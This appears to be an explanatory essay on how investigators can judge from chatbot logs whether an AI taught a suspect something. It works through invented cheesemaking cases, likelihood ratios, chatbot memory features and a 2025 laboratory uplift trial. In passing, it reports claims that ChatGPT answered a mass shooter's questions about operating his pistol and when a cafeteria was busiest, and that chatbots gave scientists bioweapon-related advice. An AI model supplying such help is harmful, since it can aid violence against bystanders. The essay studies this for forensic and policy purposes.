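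The learning rate is the most dangerous of the four numbers. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that Nora knows about long-life milk and assumes that each chatbot reply on the subject has a 15% chance of teaching her. After ten replies, the probability that she knows is 1 − 0.70 × 0.85¹⁰, or about 86%, even if she writes nothing more about milk. The rise from 30% to 86% comes entirely from the assumption that chatbot replies teach people, so using this calculation to find out whether the chatbot taught her would be circular.

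### From cooperative users to a suspect

The participants in Yu's experiment wanted to do well on the final test and had nothing to gain by pretending to be ignorant. A suspect may pretend, which can make a simple question much weaker evidence of ignorance. Suppose that 40% of people who don't know about long-life milk would ask "Why won't my milk set?" at some point, compared with 5% of those who do know. With these invented figures, people who don't know are 8 times as likely to ask. If the people who know might be posing as beginners, perhaps 30% of them would ask it too, and the ratio falls to 0.40 / 0.30, or about 1.3. If we start from even odds, the question then raises the probability that Nora didn't know to only 57%, instead of 89%.

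The log alone can't show which figures are right. An analyst who thinks Nora was pretending to know less than she did needs evidence from outside the log, such as a message to a friend. Without it, the analyst could take technical questions as a sign that she knew a lot and simple ones as a sign that she was hiding it, so any question would fit the theory.

Most simple questions from knowledgeable people are probably innocent. A careful cook may check a quantity she has used for years, and someone trying a new chatbot may ask a question she can already answer to see whether it is reliable. Even an honest request for a basic explanation doesn't show that the person lacked the knowledge, since people forget things or want a clearer explanation.

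Expert wording can be just as misleading. Nora might paste a paragraph from a dairy textbook and ask what it means. A program that scored vocabulary would rate her highly because of the technical terms, although her question shows that she didn't understand the passage. An analyst should search for long or polished phrases in the suspect's downloads and web history, and judge the suspect's knowledge from the words around the pasted text. A language model can also write a query in the style of a particular kind of user, as the 2025 work on query variants illustrates, so style alone is an increasingly poor guide to who wrote a message.

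A question's content is usually more informative than its style, because some questions make sense only if the writer already knows or believes something. The table gives examples from Nora's log.

| Entry | What it supports | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| She asks whether vegetarian rennet is as strong as the calf kind, before any surviving reply mentions rennet | She had met rennet and knew that there was more than one kind | An earlier conversation that no longer exists, or a question the software suggested |
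| She asks how long to boil the rennet | She did not know that boiling ruins it | Careless wording, or a pose |
| She asks why her milk won't set | She wanted an explanation that day | She may have suspected the answer and wanted it confirmed |
| Her questions are longer and more technical in March than in February | Her wording changed | A switch from phone to laptop, or pasted text |
| She never asks about salt | Very little | She may have known about salt, asked someone else or not thought of it |

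The question about boiling is useful because it contains a mistake that someone who understood rennet would rarely make. It would be stronger evidence if Nora had acted on it. If she boiled three bottles of rennet and then complained that none of them worked, pretending not to know would have wasted her money and several batches of cheese. But her mistake concerns only the effect of heat, so she might still have known that rennet sets milk.

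Comparing Nora with herself avoids some of the problems of comparing her with a group. If she has kept accounts for 15 years, the analyst can look at how she asks chatbots about bookkeeping. If she routinely asks things that any bookkeeper knows, her simple questions about cheese are poor evidence that she knew little about it. If her bookkeeping questions are short and precise while her cheese questions ramble, the contrast may suggest that she knew less about cheese. There is some support for following the same people over time. Palotti and colleagues describe a study in which Wildemuth tested microbiology students before a course, at the end of it and six months later, and found that they chose better search terms as their knowledge grew. Wildemuth measured the students' knowledge with tests, however, and an investigator would have to infer Nora's from the bookkeeping she had done.

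None of the search studies shows how often an analyst reading one person's chatbot messages would misjudge what that person already knew. Researchers could find out by testing volunteers on a list of key items, letting them use a chatbot for a project, and asking analysts to judge from the logs which items each volunteer had known at the start. The researchers should tell some volunteers to hide what they know. They would then need to report the two kinds of error separately, since overestimating what a volunteer knew would wrongly clear the chatbot of supplying that knowledge, while underestimating it would wrongly blame the chatbot.

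## Does the order show that the chatbot supplied the knowledge?

The order of Emil's entries can rule out some explanations, though his wording doesn't establish what he already knew. For each key item, the investigator compares when Emil first mentioned it with when a chatbot reply first supplied it. If Emil mentioned it first, that reply did not introduce it to him. If the reply came first and Emil then used the item, the chatbot is a possible source. When the margins of error of the two entries overlap, the investigator can't tell which came first. The comparison works best with complete logs, which we assume for now because missing records need a separate adjustment.

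Emil first names rennet on 10 March (E3), and his log contains no chatbot reply before 14 March, so the chatbot did not introduce rennet to him. He may have learned of it only days earlier, from the results pages of his first two searches.

The order is reversed for calcium chloride. The chatbot suggested it on 14 March (E4), a day before Emil first mentioned it (E5) and three days before his receipt (E6). The chatbot could therefore have been his source, but other explanations are possible. Salt never appears in the log, so this comparison can't be made for it.

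### The same problem in false confessions

Police have long had to work out who named a detail first. When a suspect confesses, detectives look for facts that only the culprit could know, but such a fact points to guilt only if the suspect didn't hear it from them. Garrett (*The Substance of False Confessions*, 2010) studied 40 people who had confessed to rapes or murders and whom DNA testing later cleared. He obtained trial or pretrial records for 38 of them, and according to the police, 36 of those had given specific details of the crime. Since they were innocent, they must have got the details from someone else. Garrett thinks the police probably disclosed them during questioning in many cases, though he often couldn't tell from the written records what had happened.

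Jeffrey Deskovic, a teenager in New York State, told police that he had hit a murdered classmate with a Gatorade bottle. The prosecutor assured jurors that detectives had not told Deskovic about their evidence, and the jury convicted him. He served more than 15 years before new DNA tests matched another man, who confessed. The police had recorded only 35 minutes of one session, turning the tape recorder on and off. A later inquiry by the district attorney's office concluded that either the police had given Deskovic the details directly or their questioning at his school had spread them.

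Unlike most of those interrogations, a chatbot log usually records both sides. This helps because people often misremember who said something first. In the Innocence Project's *Research Focuses on False Confessions*, Garrett describes police who realised they had contaminated a confession only after they saw the videotape. Emil may also be sincerely wrong if he tells investigators that he knew about calcium chloride all along.

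### When the suspect names the item first

Suppose Emil had asked about calcium chloride on 12 March, two days before the reply that suggested it. This would rule out that reply as his source, but he might still have learned about the chemical from AI, through a second account, another company's chatbot or an AI summary. A friend could also have told him.

Users can now move conversations from one company's chatbot to another's, which makes it easier to overlook that a suspect used a second chatbot. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* (April 2026 version) describes how to upload a full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and continue the conversations in Gemini. Imported chats have an icon in the list, so an investigator who sees it should look for the original account. The feature was not available in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

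Claude can import a summary instead. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt for getting the old chatbot to list everything it has stored about the user, in the user's own words where possible and with the date each entry was saved, if available. The user pastes the list into Claude, which extracts the main points and stores them as separate entries.

If one of those entries read "2 March: wants to try calcium chloride", the investigator should treat this apparent early first mention as a lead to the original conversation, because a language model wrote the list and may have changed Emil's words or the date. The absence of such an entry would be only weak evidence that Emil hadn't mentioned it, since Anthropic warns that Claude may not keep imported personal details unrelated to work.

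### When the reply comes first

Emil may have known about calcium chloride on 14 March and had no reason to mention it. People often describe a problem without suggesting a solution, as patients do with doctors. He might also have wanted to check his aunt's suggestion and left it out to avoid influencing the answer.

The timing of Emil's purchase is weak evidence that he learned the remedy from the chatbot. He searched for a shop the day after the reply, which fits someone who has just learned what to buy. But the soft curd could have prompted both the question and the purchase, since someone who already knew the remedy would have had little reason to buy it until a batch failed.

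The reply may also have drawn on Emil's own material. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (October 2026 version), replies can use past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Suppose Emil's aunt emailed him a recipe with calcium chloride in February, and he later connected his email to ChatGPT. The chatbot might then have suggested the ingredient because it was in her email. It would be the first to name the ingredient in the chat log, although Emil had received the recipe weeks earlier. A similar problem can arise with Gemini, whose replies can draw on a user's search history and email if the user grants access, according to Google's *Make the switch*.

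ChatGPT may list the sources of such personal context below a reply. An investigator should look for this list, but OpenAI warns that it may be incomplete and that it doesn't appear when a user shares a conversation through a link. Some rules about memory help rule out a connection. A temporary chat can draw on existing memories but doesn't add to them, so an item Emil typed there would not reach a later conversation through memory unless he saved the chat. Dates also help, because ChatGPT relied on saved memories until 10 April 2025, when it began to reference all past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

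Finally, Emil could have learned about calcium chloride from someone else after the reply appeared. About a day passed between the reply and his search for a shop, so he could have left the reply unread and phoned his aunt instead.

| What the log shows | Rival explanation | Records that could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Emil names the item first | He met it in another account or chatbot | Sign-up emails, payments, installed apps and import icons, followed by a request to that company |
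| Emil names the item first | An AI summary showed it to him | The search company's copy of the summary, a cached page or a screenshot |
| Emil names the item first | A person told him | Messages, call records and an interview with that person |
| The reply names the item first | He already knew and was checking, or described only the problem | Notes, recipes, messages or purchases from before 14 March |
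| The reply names the item first | The reply drew on his own chats, files or email | The list of sources below the reply, the memories saved at the time and the connected apps |
| The reply names the item first | He learned it elsewhere before he used it | Calls, messages and video history from 14 and 15 March |

Physical objects can also help. If the brand on the bottle in Emil's kitchen doesn't match the receipt, he may have owned another bottle before 14 March. The investigator won't be able to rule out every explanation, because a conversation in Emil's aunt's kitchen may have left no record.

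### Copied errors

A peculiar mistake has fewer possible sources than a correct fact about cheese. Suppose the reply included an instruction to let the milk stand for exactly 43 minutes after adding calcium chloride, and the experts can't find a recipe with this figure. Emil's notebook contains the entry "43 min", and his phone shows that he set a 43-minute timer on 18 March. The notebook and the timer connect his work to the reply much more closely than the dates do.

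A likelihood ratio can express how strongly the figure of 43 minutes links a suspect to the chatbot's reply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the people who followed the reply would write down 43 minutes, compared with 1 in 200 people who learned about calcium chloride from a book. The ratio is then 0.5 / 0.005, or 100, in favour of the reply over a book. It could be far lower if the alternative is another chatbot, because different chatbots often make the same mistakes.

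Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to measure how often models give the same wrong answer. In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced a match one third of the time. In another set, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

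Multiple-choice tests probably overstate the problem for Emil's case, since a model that errs has only a few wrong answers to choose from. A chatbot writing freely could give 43 minutes, 50 minutes or no figure at all. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, studied less constrained mistakes by giving five models about 40,000 programming prompts each and looking for the names of software packages that did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different names, and all five produced 104 of them. On average, the names two models shared made up 21.9% of their combined list. If both lists are the same length, about 36% of the names on either list are also on the other (2 × 0.219 / 1.219).

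Churilov also cites a study of 2024 models in which 81% of the invented names each appeared in only one model's answers. However, he collected only one answer per prompt from each model. With repeated attempts, the models might have produced more of each other's names.

If *s* is the chance that another chatbot would have made the same mistake, the ratio in favour of Emil's chatbot over the other one is 1/*s*. For illustration, the figures above would give ratios of 2.8 (Churilov's 36%), 1.7 (the 60% from Kim and colleagues) and 1.1 (the 87% from the Colombian test). The 43 minutes could therefore be strong evidence that Emil used a chatbot instead of a book but weak evidence about which chatbot, which may not matter to a jury but would matter to a regulator deciding which company to investigate.

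Chatbots may share a mistake because they learned it from the same text. Churilov suggests that several models could learn a wrong package name from tutorials that use an informal one. Emil could have read a tutorial containing the 43-minute figure himself, so the examiner should search for that figure on web pages and in books he could have seen.

The examiner also has to confirm that an apparent mistake really is a mistake. Churilov's earlier list of package names that all five models had supposedly invented included 26 that came from correct code, because a package's name can differ from the name a program uses to load it. Likewise, a cheesemaker from another region might recognise the 43 minutes as a real figure.

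The examiner can ask the chatbot Emil's question many times to find out how often it gives the figure. This test becomes less reliable the longer the examiner waits. Spichiger and Adelstein (2025), in *Preserving meaning of evidence from evolving systems*, argue that when a system keeps changing, preserving the trace alone does not stop the evidence from decaying. In Churilov's experiment, the name he used to reach one DeepSeek model nominally stood for version 3.2, but responses from the same period carried the identifier of a version 4 model. An examiner who waits from March until December may test a different model under the same name. It is better to run the test soon after the arrest and keep all the replies.

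Even a unique mistake that matches the chatbot's reply may not show that Emil learned the key item from the chatbot. He might have known about calcium chloride for years and taken only the waiting time from the reply, in which case the match would show only that he used it. If he had first asked whether 43 minutes was long enough, the chatbot might have got that number from him.

### Items the suspect didn't ask for

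Suppose Emil had asked only how long to press his cheese, and the reply added that shop-bought milk needs calcium chloride. Nothing in his question would have led the chatbot to the ingredient, so unless the suggestion came from its memory or his files, the chatbot introduced it. The actual entry of 14 March is less clear, because Emil described a soft curd, which could have prompted the chatbot to suggest a remedy.

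Some questions show that the person asking already knew part of an item. If Emil asked whether he could add "some kind of salt" to firm up the curd, he would already know that such a remedy existed, and the reply would supply only its name. The coders should then split the item in two and date each part separately, because treating calcium chloride as a single item would credit the chatbot with something Emil already knew.

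An unprompted suggestion shows what the chatbot introduced, but Emil's question about pressing doesn't indicate whether he already knew the remedy. His next message may be more useful. "What's that?" would suggest that the item was new to him. Instead, he looked for a shop, which a beginner might do, but so might an experienced cheesemaker who had run out.

### How much the order is worth

In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline on using the likelihood ratio to weigh findings for a court in every forensic discipline. Digital examiners have been slow to adopt this method. Overill and Collie (2021) write in *Quantitative evaluation of the results of digital forensic investigations* that digital forensics does not generally quantify its results, and they recommend Bayesian and other numerical methods to help it catch up.

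Emil had not named calcium chloride before the reply appeared, either because he didn't know about it or because he knew but hadn't mentioned it. Suppose, as an invented figure, that someone who knew about it would have named it first in 70% of such logs. The probability of not naming it first is then 0.3 for someone who knew about it and 1 for someone who didn't, since that person could not have named it. The ratio is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, in favour of Emil not having known. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability that he didn't know rises from 50% to about 77%.

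The result also depends on the starting odds. If Emil had worked in a dairy, a court might think there was only a 20% chance that he had never heard of calcium chloride. The same ratio would raise that to about 45%.

If Emil had named the item first, the evidence would have been much stronger. People who don't know an item may still appear to name it if they paste text or click a suggested question. If that happens in 1% of logs, a first mention favours prior knowledge by a ratio of 0.70 / 0.01, or 70. The comparison can therefore give stronger evidence that a chatbot reply wasn't the source than that it was.

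### A Swiss case about missing phone signals

The same reasoning applies to other digital evidence that investigators expected but did not find. Biedermann and Vuille (2016), in *Digital evidence, ‘absence’ of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning*, discuss a Swiss man whom prosecutors suspected of throwing a hand grenade at his estranged wife. Police detected no signals from his mobile devices at the scene. When ruling on his pretrial detention, a court said this did not necessarily mean he had not been there.

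Biedermann and Vuille object that the court considered only the prosecution's explanation. They assume, for illustration, that if the man was at the scene, there was a 99% chance that he had his devices with him and a 90% chance that the police would then have detected them. Police would therefore have found a signal about 89% of the time (0.99 × 0.9) and missed it about 11% of the time. If he was elsewhere, they were almost certain to find no signal. The absence of a signal was therefore about nine times more probable if he was elsewhere, which the paper rounds to a ratio on the order of 10 for the defence. The court treated this absence as neutral, but it counted in his favour. It did not prove his innocence, and his DNA profile matched a sample from the grenade's lever.

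An investigator who writes that Emil's log is "consistent with" learning from the chatbot likewise leaves out the rival explanation, that he already knew. The log is consistent with that too. Readers need to know how much more probable the log is under one explanation than under the other.

### Why the 70% is the weak point

The ratio depends almost entirely on the chance, *m*, that someone who already knew the item would have named it. It equals 1 / (1 − *m*).

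| Chance that a knower would have named it first | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Emil didn't know, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 59% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 95% | 20 | 95% |

For Emil, 70% is probably too high, because he had few occasions to mention calcium chloride. Suppose someone who already knew about it has a 33% chance of naming it in each relevant question. After three such questions, the chance that they have named it is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Emil asked only two, one about the dose of rennet and one about the soft curd. That gives 1 − 0.67², or about 55%, which lowers the ratio to 2.2 and the final probability to 69%. This calculation treats the two questions as independent, but someone who leaves out the name once is likely to do so again, which would bring the ratio still closer to 1.

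The chance also varies between items. A knower might well mention calcium chloride when the curd is soft, but would rarely mention that cheese needs salt. If only 5% of knowers would mention salt, its absence has a ratio of 1.05 and is practically useless as evidence.

Researchers could measure *m* for an item like calcium chloride. They would recruit people who know about it, give them a chatbot and milk that sets poorly, and count how many name the ingredient before it appears in a reply. They should test participants' knowledge several weeks earlier, with the question about calcium chloride hidden among others, so that the test doesn't remind them of it. Testing them afterwards would be worse, because they might have learned about it from the chatbot.

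If 70 out of 100 such volunteers named calcium chloride first, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, giving a ratio between 2.6 and 4.8. If 14 out of 20 did, the ratio would be between about 2 and 10. These ranges account only for chance variation in who volunteers, not for the possibility that a suspect is hiding what they know.

Forensic scientists disagree about whether an expert may use a figure like 70% before anyone has measured it. Biedermann and Vuille argue that each case is unique, so its probabilities can express an evaluator's reasoned belief. Others may disagree with the values, and the evaluator can vary them to see how much the result changes. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects ratios based on personal probabilities and recommends that experts estimate ratios from data and report how precise the estimates are.

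Researchers also disagree about whether experts should give such a ratio to a court. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) argue that Bayesian decision theory covers a person's own decisions and doesn't justify handing one person's ratio to another. They also want experts to describe the ratio's uncertainty by showing how it changes under different assumptions. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) criticised the article's case against the ratio in a commentary.

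For chatbot logs, the argument for requiring data is more persuasive. Examiners have little experience from which to judge how often knowledgeable people name an ingredient, and an experiment would be inexpensive. Until someone runs one, reporting the whole table is more honest than reporting any single row. Giving no estimate would not avoid the problem, because an investigator who infers ignorance from Emil's failure to name the ingredient has already assumed that someone who knew it would probably have named it.

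The examiner should at least choose the range before reading the log. Biedermann and Vuille call this pre-assessment, which means listing the possible findings and their probabilities under each explanation before doing the analysis. Otherwise, an examiner who has already seen that Emil never named calcium chloride may be unknowingly influenced by this and decide that someone who already had the knowledge would almost certainly have named it.

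### From not knowing to learning from the chatbot

Even if Emil didn't know about calcium chloride before the reply, he may have learned about it from someone else the next day. Suppose the investigator finds no relevant calls or videos and estimates a 90% chance that the reply taught him, given that he didn't know before. If the probability that he didn't know before is 77%, the probability that he learned it from the chatbot is 0.77 × 0.9, or about 69%. If the 77% is lowered to 69% because his log is short, the result is about 62%. A copied error could raise these results considerably, and a February recipe from his aunt could sharply reduce them.

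An expert's report would normally stop before these final percentages. According to the model wording in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, a ratio alone cannot determine which explanation is most probable, because that also depends on the other information in the case. Combining the two is generally the court's job. A 2025 review of the research, *What is the best way to present LRs*, concluded that existing studies do not settle how to explain a ratio to jurors.

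For Emil, the examiner could report that his failure to name calcium chloride before 14 March is 1.4 to 3.3 times as probable if he didn't know about it as if he did. The report should add that this range assumes that the logs are complete and that 30% to 70% of people who knew about the ingredient would have named it before the chatbot did. It should state separately that the chatbot suggested calcium chloride a day before Emil first mentioned it, and that the examiner found no earlier purchase, note or message about it.

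## Did the chatbot's answer change what the suspect could do?

A chatbot can be the source of an item without being the only way the suspect could have learned it, as with Nora's unopened cookbook. Even if Emil learned about calcium chloride from the chatbot on 14 March, the log can't show whether he would otherwise have found it on a cheesemaking forum the next evening or given up first.

How much the chatbot mattered depends on Emil's persistence as well as on how hard the remedy is to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that Emil has a 20% chance of finding the remedy each evening he searches without a chatbot, and a 10% chance of giving up for good after each unsuccessful evening. His chance of finding it before giving up is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%, and if he does find it, it takes him between three and four evenings on average. If his chance of giving up after each unsuccessful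 evening were only 2%, his chance of finding the remedy would rise to about 93%.

### The argument that the information was public

Companies often reply that their chatbot only repeated what anyone could look up. When Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters said ChatGPT had given factual answers with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, used the same words after a victim's widow sued the company, according to PBS. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make a similar argument about biology, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. They say the answers reflect public information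 and do not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledge continuing risks.

Some of the information was plainly available without the chatbot. The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation* reports that the widow's suit mentions how to operate a weapon and when a campus cafeteria was busiest. A manual explains how to operate a weapon, and a student could see when the cafeteria was busy. The suspect may also have had people to ask about guns. The Straits Times' *Florida investigating ChatGPT role in US mass shooting* reports that, according to the local sheriff, the suspect had taken part in training programmes at the sheriff's office.

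Even if the suspect could have found the same help elsewhere, that may not settle who is liable. Uthmeier said that under Florida law, anyone who aids or counsels a crime can bear the same responsibility as the person who commits it. That description makes no exception for help that was available elsewhere. OpenAI also asked a judge to dismiss the widow's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the suspect planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

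A fact can be public and still be hard to use, which weakens the argument. Plenty of books explain how to firm up a soft curd, but Emil has to find that advice starting from what he can see. If he searches for "cheese too soft", he may get pages about ripening. If he finds the right forum, one person may recommend more rennet, another warmer milk and a third calcium chloride. He then has to choose between them and work out the right amount or temperature for his own pot of milk. A chatbot can identify the problem, choose a remedy and adapt it to his pot in one reply to his description.

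Photographs make it even easier to get a tailored answer. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the Florida suspect uploaded pictures of his own pistol and ammunition, and ChatGPT replied about those particular items. The facts were public, but the chatbot had matched them to his equipment. For a common pistol this saves little work, because the manual gives nearly the same information. It could save much more when the equipment has an unusual fault and the user doesn't know what to call it.

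A chatbot can also raise points the user wouldn't have searched for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one for its maker, told the Times that it answered questions he "hadn’t thought to ask", according to SFist. If that happens to an expert, it probably happens to beginners too, although they may be less able to tell which of the extra points matter.

The number of items also matters. If Emil needed three items and had a 71% chance of finding each before giving up, his chance of finding all three would be 0.71³, or about 36%. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who persists with one item is likely to persist with the others. It would be much higher if a single cookbook contained all three in the right order, since its author would already have done the selecting. An investigator testing the public-availability argument should look for one source that covers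 the whole project at the suspect's level, as well as checking each fact separately.

### Progress after a long failure

The timeline can give some evidence of how hard an item was to find. Suppose Emil's log were longer than the real one and showed nine soft batches over three weeks, each followed by a search that didn't turn up calcium chloride. Then the chatbot suggests it, he buys a bottle, and the tenth batch sets firmly.

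The failed searches suggest that 20% was too optimistic. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb, puts the chance that the next search succeeds after *n* straight failures at 1 / (*n* + 2). For nine failed searches that is 1/11, or about 9%. With the same 10% chance of giving up, Emil's chance of ever finding the remedy alone falls from 71% to 50%. But someone who keeps searching through nine failures is evidently unlikely to give up, and if his chance of giving up is really 2%, his chance of finding the remedy is 83%. So a long run of failed searches shows both that the remedy was hard for him to find and that he might have found it eventually.

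This calculation matters only if the reply led to the firm curd. Hong and colleagues report that participants with chatbots in their 2025 laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day during four-hour sessions, or about one every ten minutes. When someone prompts that often, almost any success will come soon after a reply, whatever caused it. The investigator should check whether the successful batch differed from the earlier ones in the way the reply had recommended.

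Emil might have changed something else at the same time. Suppose he watched a video on 15 March and switched to another brand of milk. The experts could then make four batches, using the old and new milk, each with and without calcium chloride. If the new milk sets firmly without calcium chloride, he didn't need to add it. Such a test may be impossible with a dangerous agent, and the experts would then have to rely on notes and leftover material.

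He might also have been close to succeeding anyway. If his photographs show the curd getting firmer with each batch, the tenth could have set without the chatbot's help. Suppose the remedy gives a batch an 80% chance of setting. If the nine failed batches showed no improvement, Laplace's rule gives the tenth about a 9% chance without the remedy, so success is about nine times as probable if the remedy worked. If the earlier trend suggests a 40% chance, success is only twice as probable.

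His searches can show a similar trend. Someone who searched for "soft curd" on 1 March and "what to add to shop milk for firmer curd" on 13 March was probably about to find the answer, while someone who typed the same three words for three weeks probably wasn't. A limited search of public sources found no study of how often a breakthrough after a long failure is caused by the reply just before it, so investigators have no known rate to apply.

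### What the next searches would have returned

An investigator can try to reconstruct what Emil would have found if he had kept searching. Someone who doesn't know the remedy should first write down the queries Emil would probably have typed next, based on his earlier ones. An expert shouldn't do this, because an expert would think of calcium chloride and find it immediately.

The investigator should then recover the search results as they stood on 14 March. Web archives keep dated copies of many pages, which can show what a page contained at the time but not how high it ranked. The search company may have better records. The investigator should exclude any page that appeared later, including news reports about Emil's arrest, which might explain his method more clearly than anything he could have read at the time.

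Even if the answer was somewhere in the results, Emil would still have had to recognise it. The investigator could give the reconstructed pages to 20 beginners with the same soft curd and ask each what they would try next. If six choose calcium chloride, the estimated share of beginners who would choose it is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. That range is wide, but it is better than an expert's impression that the answer was "easy to find". A limited search of public sources found no criminal case in which anyone has tried this.

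The investigator also has to decide what "without the chatbot" means, now that search engines write AI summaries. Hong and colleagues had to block these summaries with firewalls to create a group without AI, and few people search that way at home. Emil's alternatives should include AI summaries and rival chatbots if a regulator wants to know whether one company's chatbot made a difference, but not if a government wants to know whether AI did. Emil could have done without one chatbot if three others would have given him the same answer, even though he would have failed if he had none of them.

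### How long similar people take without AI

The investigator can also compare Emil's speed with that of similar people who have no AI. Suppose Emil got a firm curd on 18 March, 16 days after his first search. The investigator recruits 20 beginners and gives them 60 days to make one. Twelve succeed, five of them within 16 days. Emil's speed is then unremarkable, since a quarter of the group was at least as fast.

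The comparison has to include the eight who never succeeded, because averaging only the successful twelve would make people without AI look faster than they are. The small group also limits what the investigator can conclude if Emil does look fast. Even if none of the 20 matched him, as many as 14% of such people might still be able to.

It is difficult to find people similar to Emil for comparison. In the 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues found that participants with only the internet were more likely to grow cells successfully if they had scored well on nonverbal reasoning. An investigator who matched Emil only by age and education could therefore choose a misleading comparison group.

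### Novices in the laboratory

The 2025 trial is the largest public experiment of this kind in laboratory biology. By then, OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR.

Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the 153 novices attended up to 39 sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block some biology answers, were off. The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and RNA quantification. The main measure was how many people completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

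| Result | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows no benefit, but it doesn't rule one out. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to succeed. Active Site points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the chatbot group would have put that group ahead.

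Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could thus range from modestly lowering the success rate to more than doubling it, although the model gave an 86% probability that chatbots raised it.

An investigator could use this estimate as a rough guide to one person. If 100 novices would succeed at a task without chatbots and 142 would succeed with them, at least 42 of the 142, or about 30%, would owe their success to a chatbot. The share would be higher if bad advice made some people fail who would otherwise have succeeded, because chatbots must then have helped more than 42 others to reach the same total. The minimum share is 62% at the top of the estimate's interval and zero at the bottom. A suspect who resembles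 the participants and succeeded with a chatbot might well have succeeded without one.

Chatbots had a clearer effect on speed. Participants with chatbots completed cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, though Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time for the other tasks. More people in the chatbot group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Someone could therefore get further with a chatbot without finishing the project, and an investigator who looked only at the final product would miss that progress.

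Neither the amount of text participants exchanged with chatbots nor the number of pictures they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. The Florida suspect sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in a year, according to Mother Jones, but that total can't show how much he gained from them. Users' own opinions may not be reliable either. Between the second and eighth weeks, chatbot users became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without chatbots became more convinced that they would have helped. Emil would therefore be guessing if he told the police that he could never have made cheese without ChatGPT.

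The trial also differs from a real plot in ways that affect the comparison. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but a suspect would. They had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for advice, whereas a suspect may have years and a knowledgeable friend.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

One explanation for the trial's result was that the chatbots gave good advice but the novices lacked the manual skill to carry it out. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tested this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on whether participants chose the right materials from a supplied set of 17 and the right method for joining them, a part of the cloning task that people can do entirely on a computer.

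| Stage of the cloning task | Participants with chatbots |
|---|---|
| Were in the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Requested the right ones, by the original count | 56 |
| Used the right ones in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original count credited 56 people with the right choice, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested other materials along with the right ones, and according to their notebooks, 23 then used a wrong combination. Of the 29 who had both the right materials and the right method, 12 (41%) succeeded. The 21% figure therefore overstates how much of the difficulty was in the hands-on work.

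Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that mistakes by the models may partly explain the low benefit. They describe 41% as the upper limit on the success rate at the hands-on step, and acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful or capable than the rest, which would make their success rate too high an estimate for the whole group.

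An investigator could make the same mistake with a receipt. Suppose Emil had bought calcium chloride, citric acid and a bottle of enzymes on the same day. The receipt would include the right remedy but wouldn't show which product he used. Fast purchases can mislead too. Hong and colleagues found that chatbot users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but got them right about as often. A quick purchase after a reply is evidence that the person acted, but only weak evidence that they had learned the right thing.

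The mistakes may be less common now. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the mid-2025 models with 2026 models and found that the newer ones no longer made several of the consequential errors and handled badly written prompts much better. They think a new trial could find a larger benefit, which seems reasonable, although better advice from a chatbot doesn't guarantee more success in the lab.

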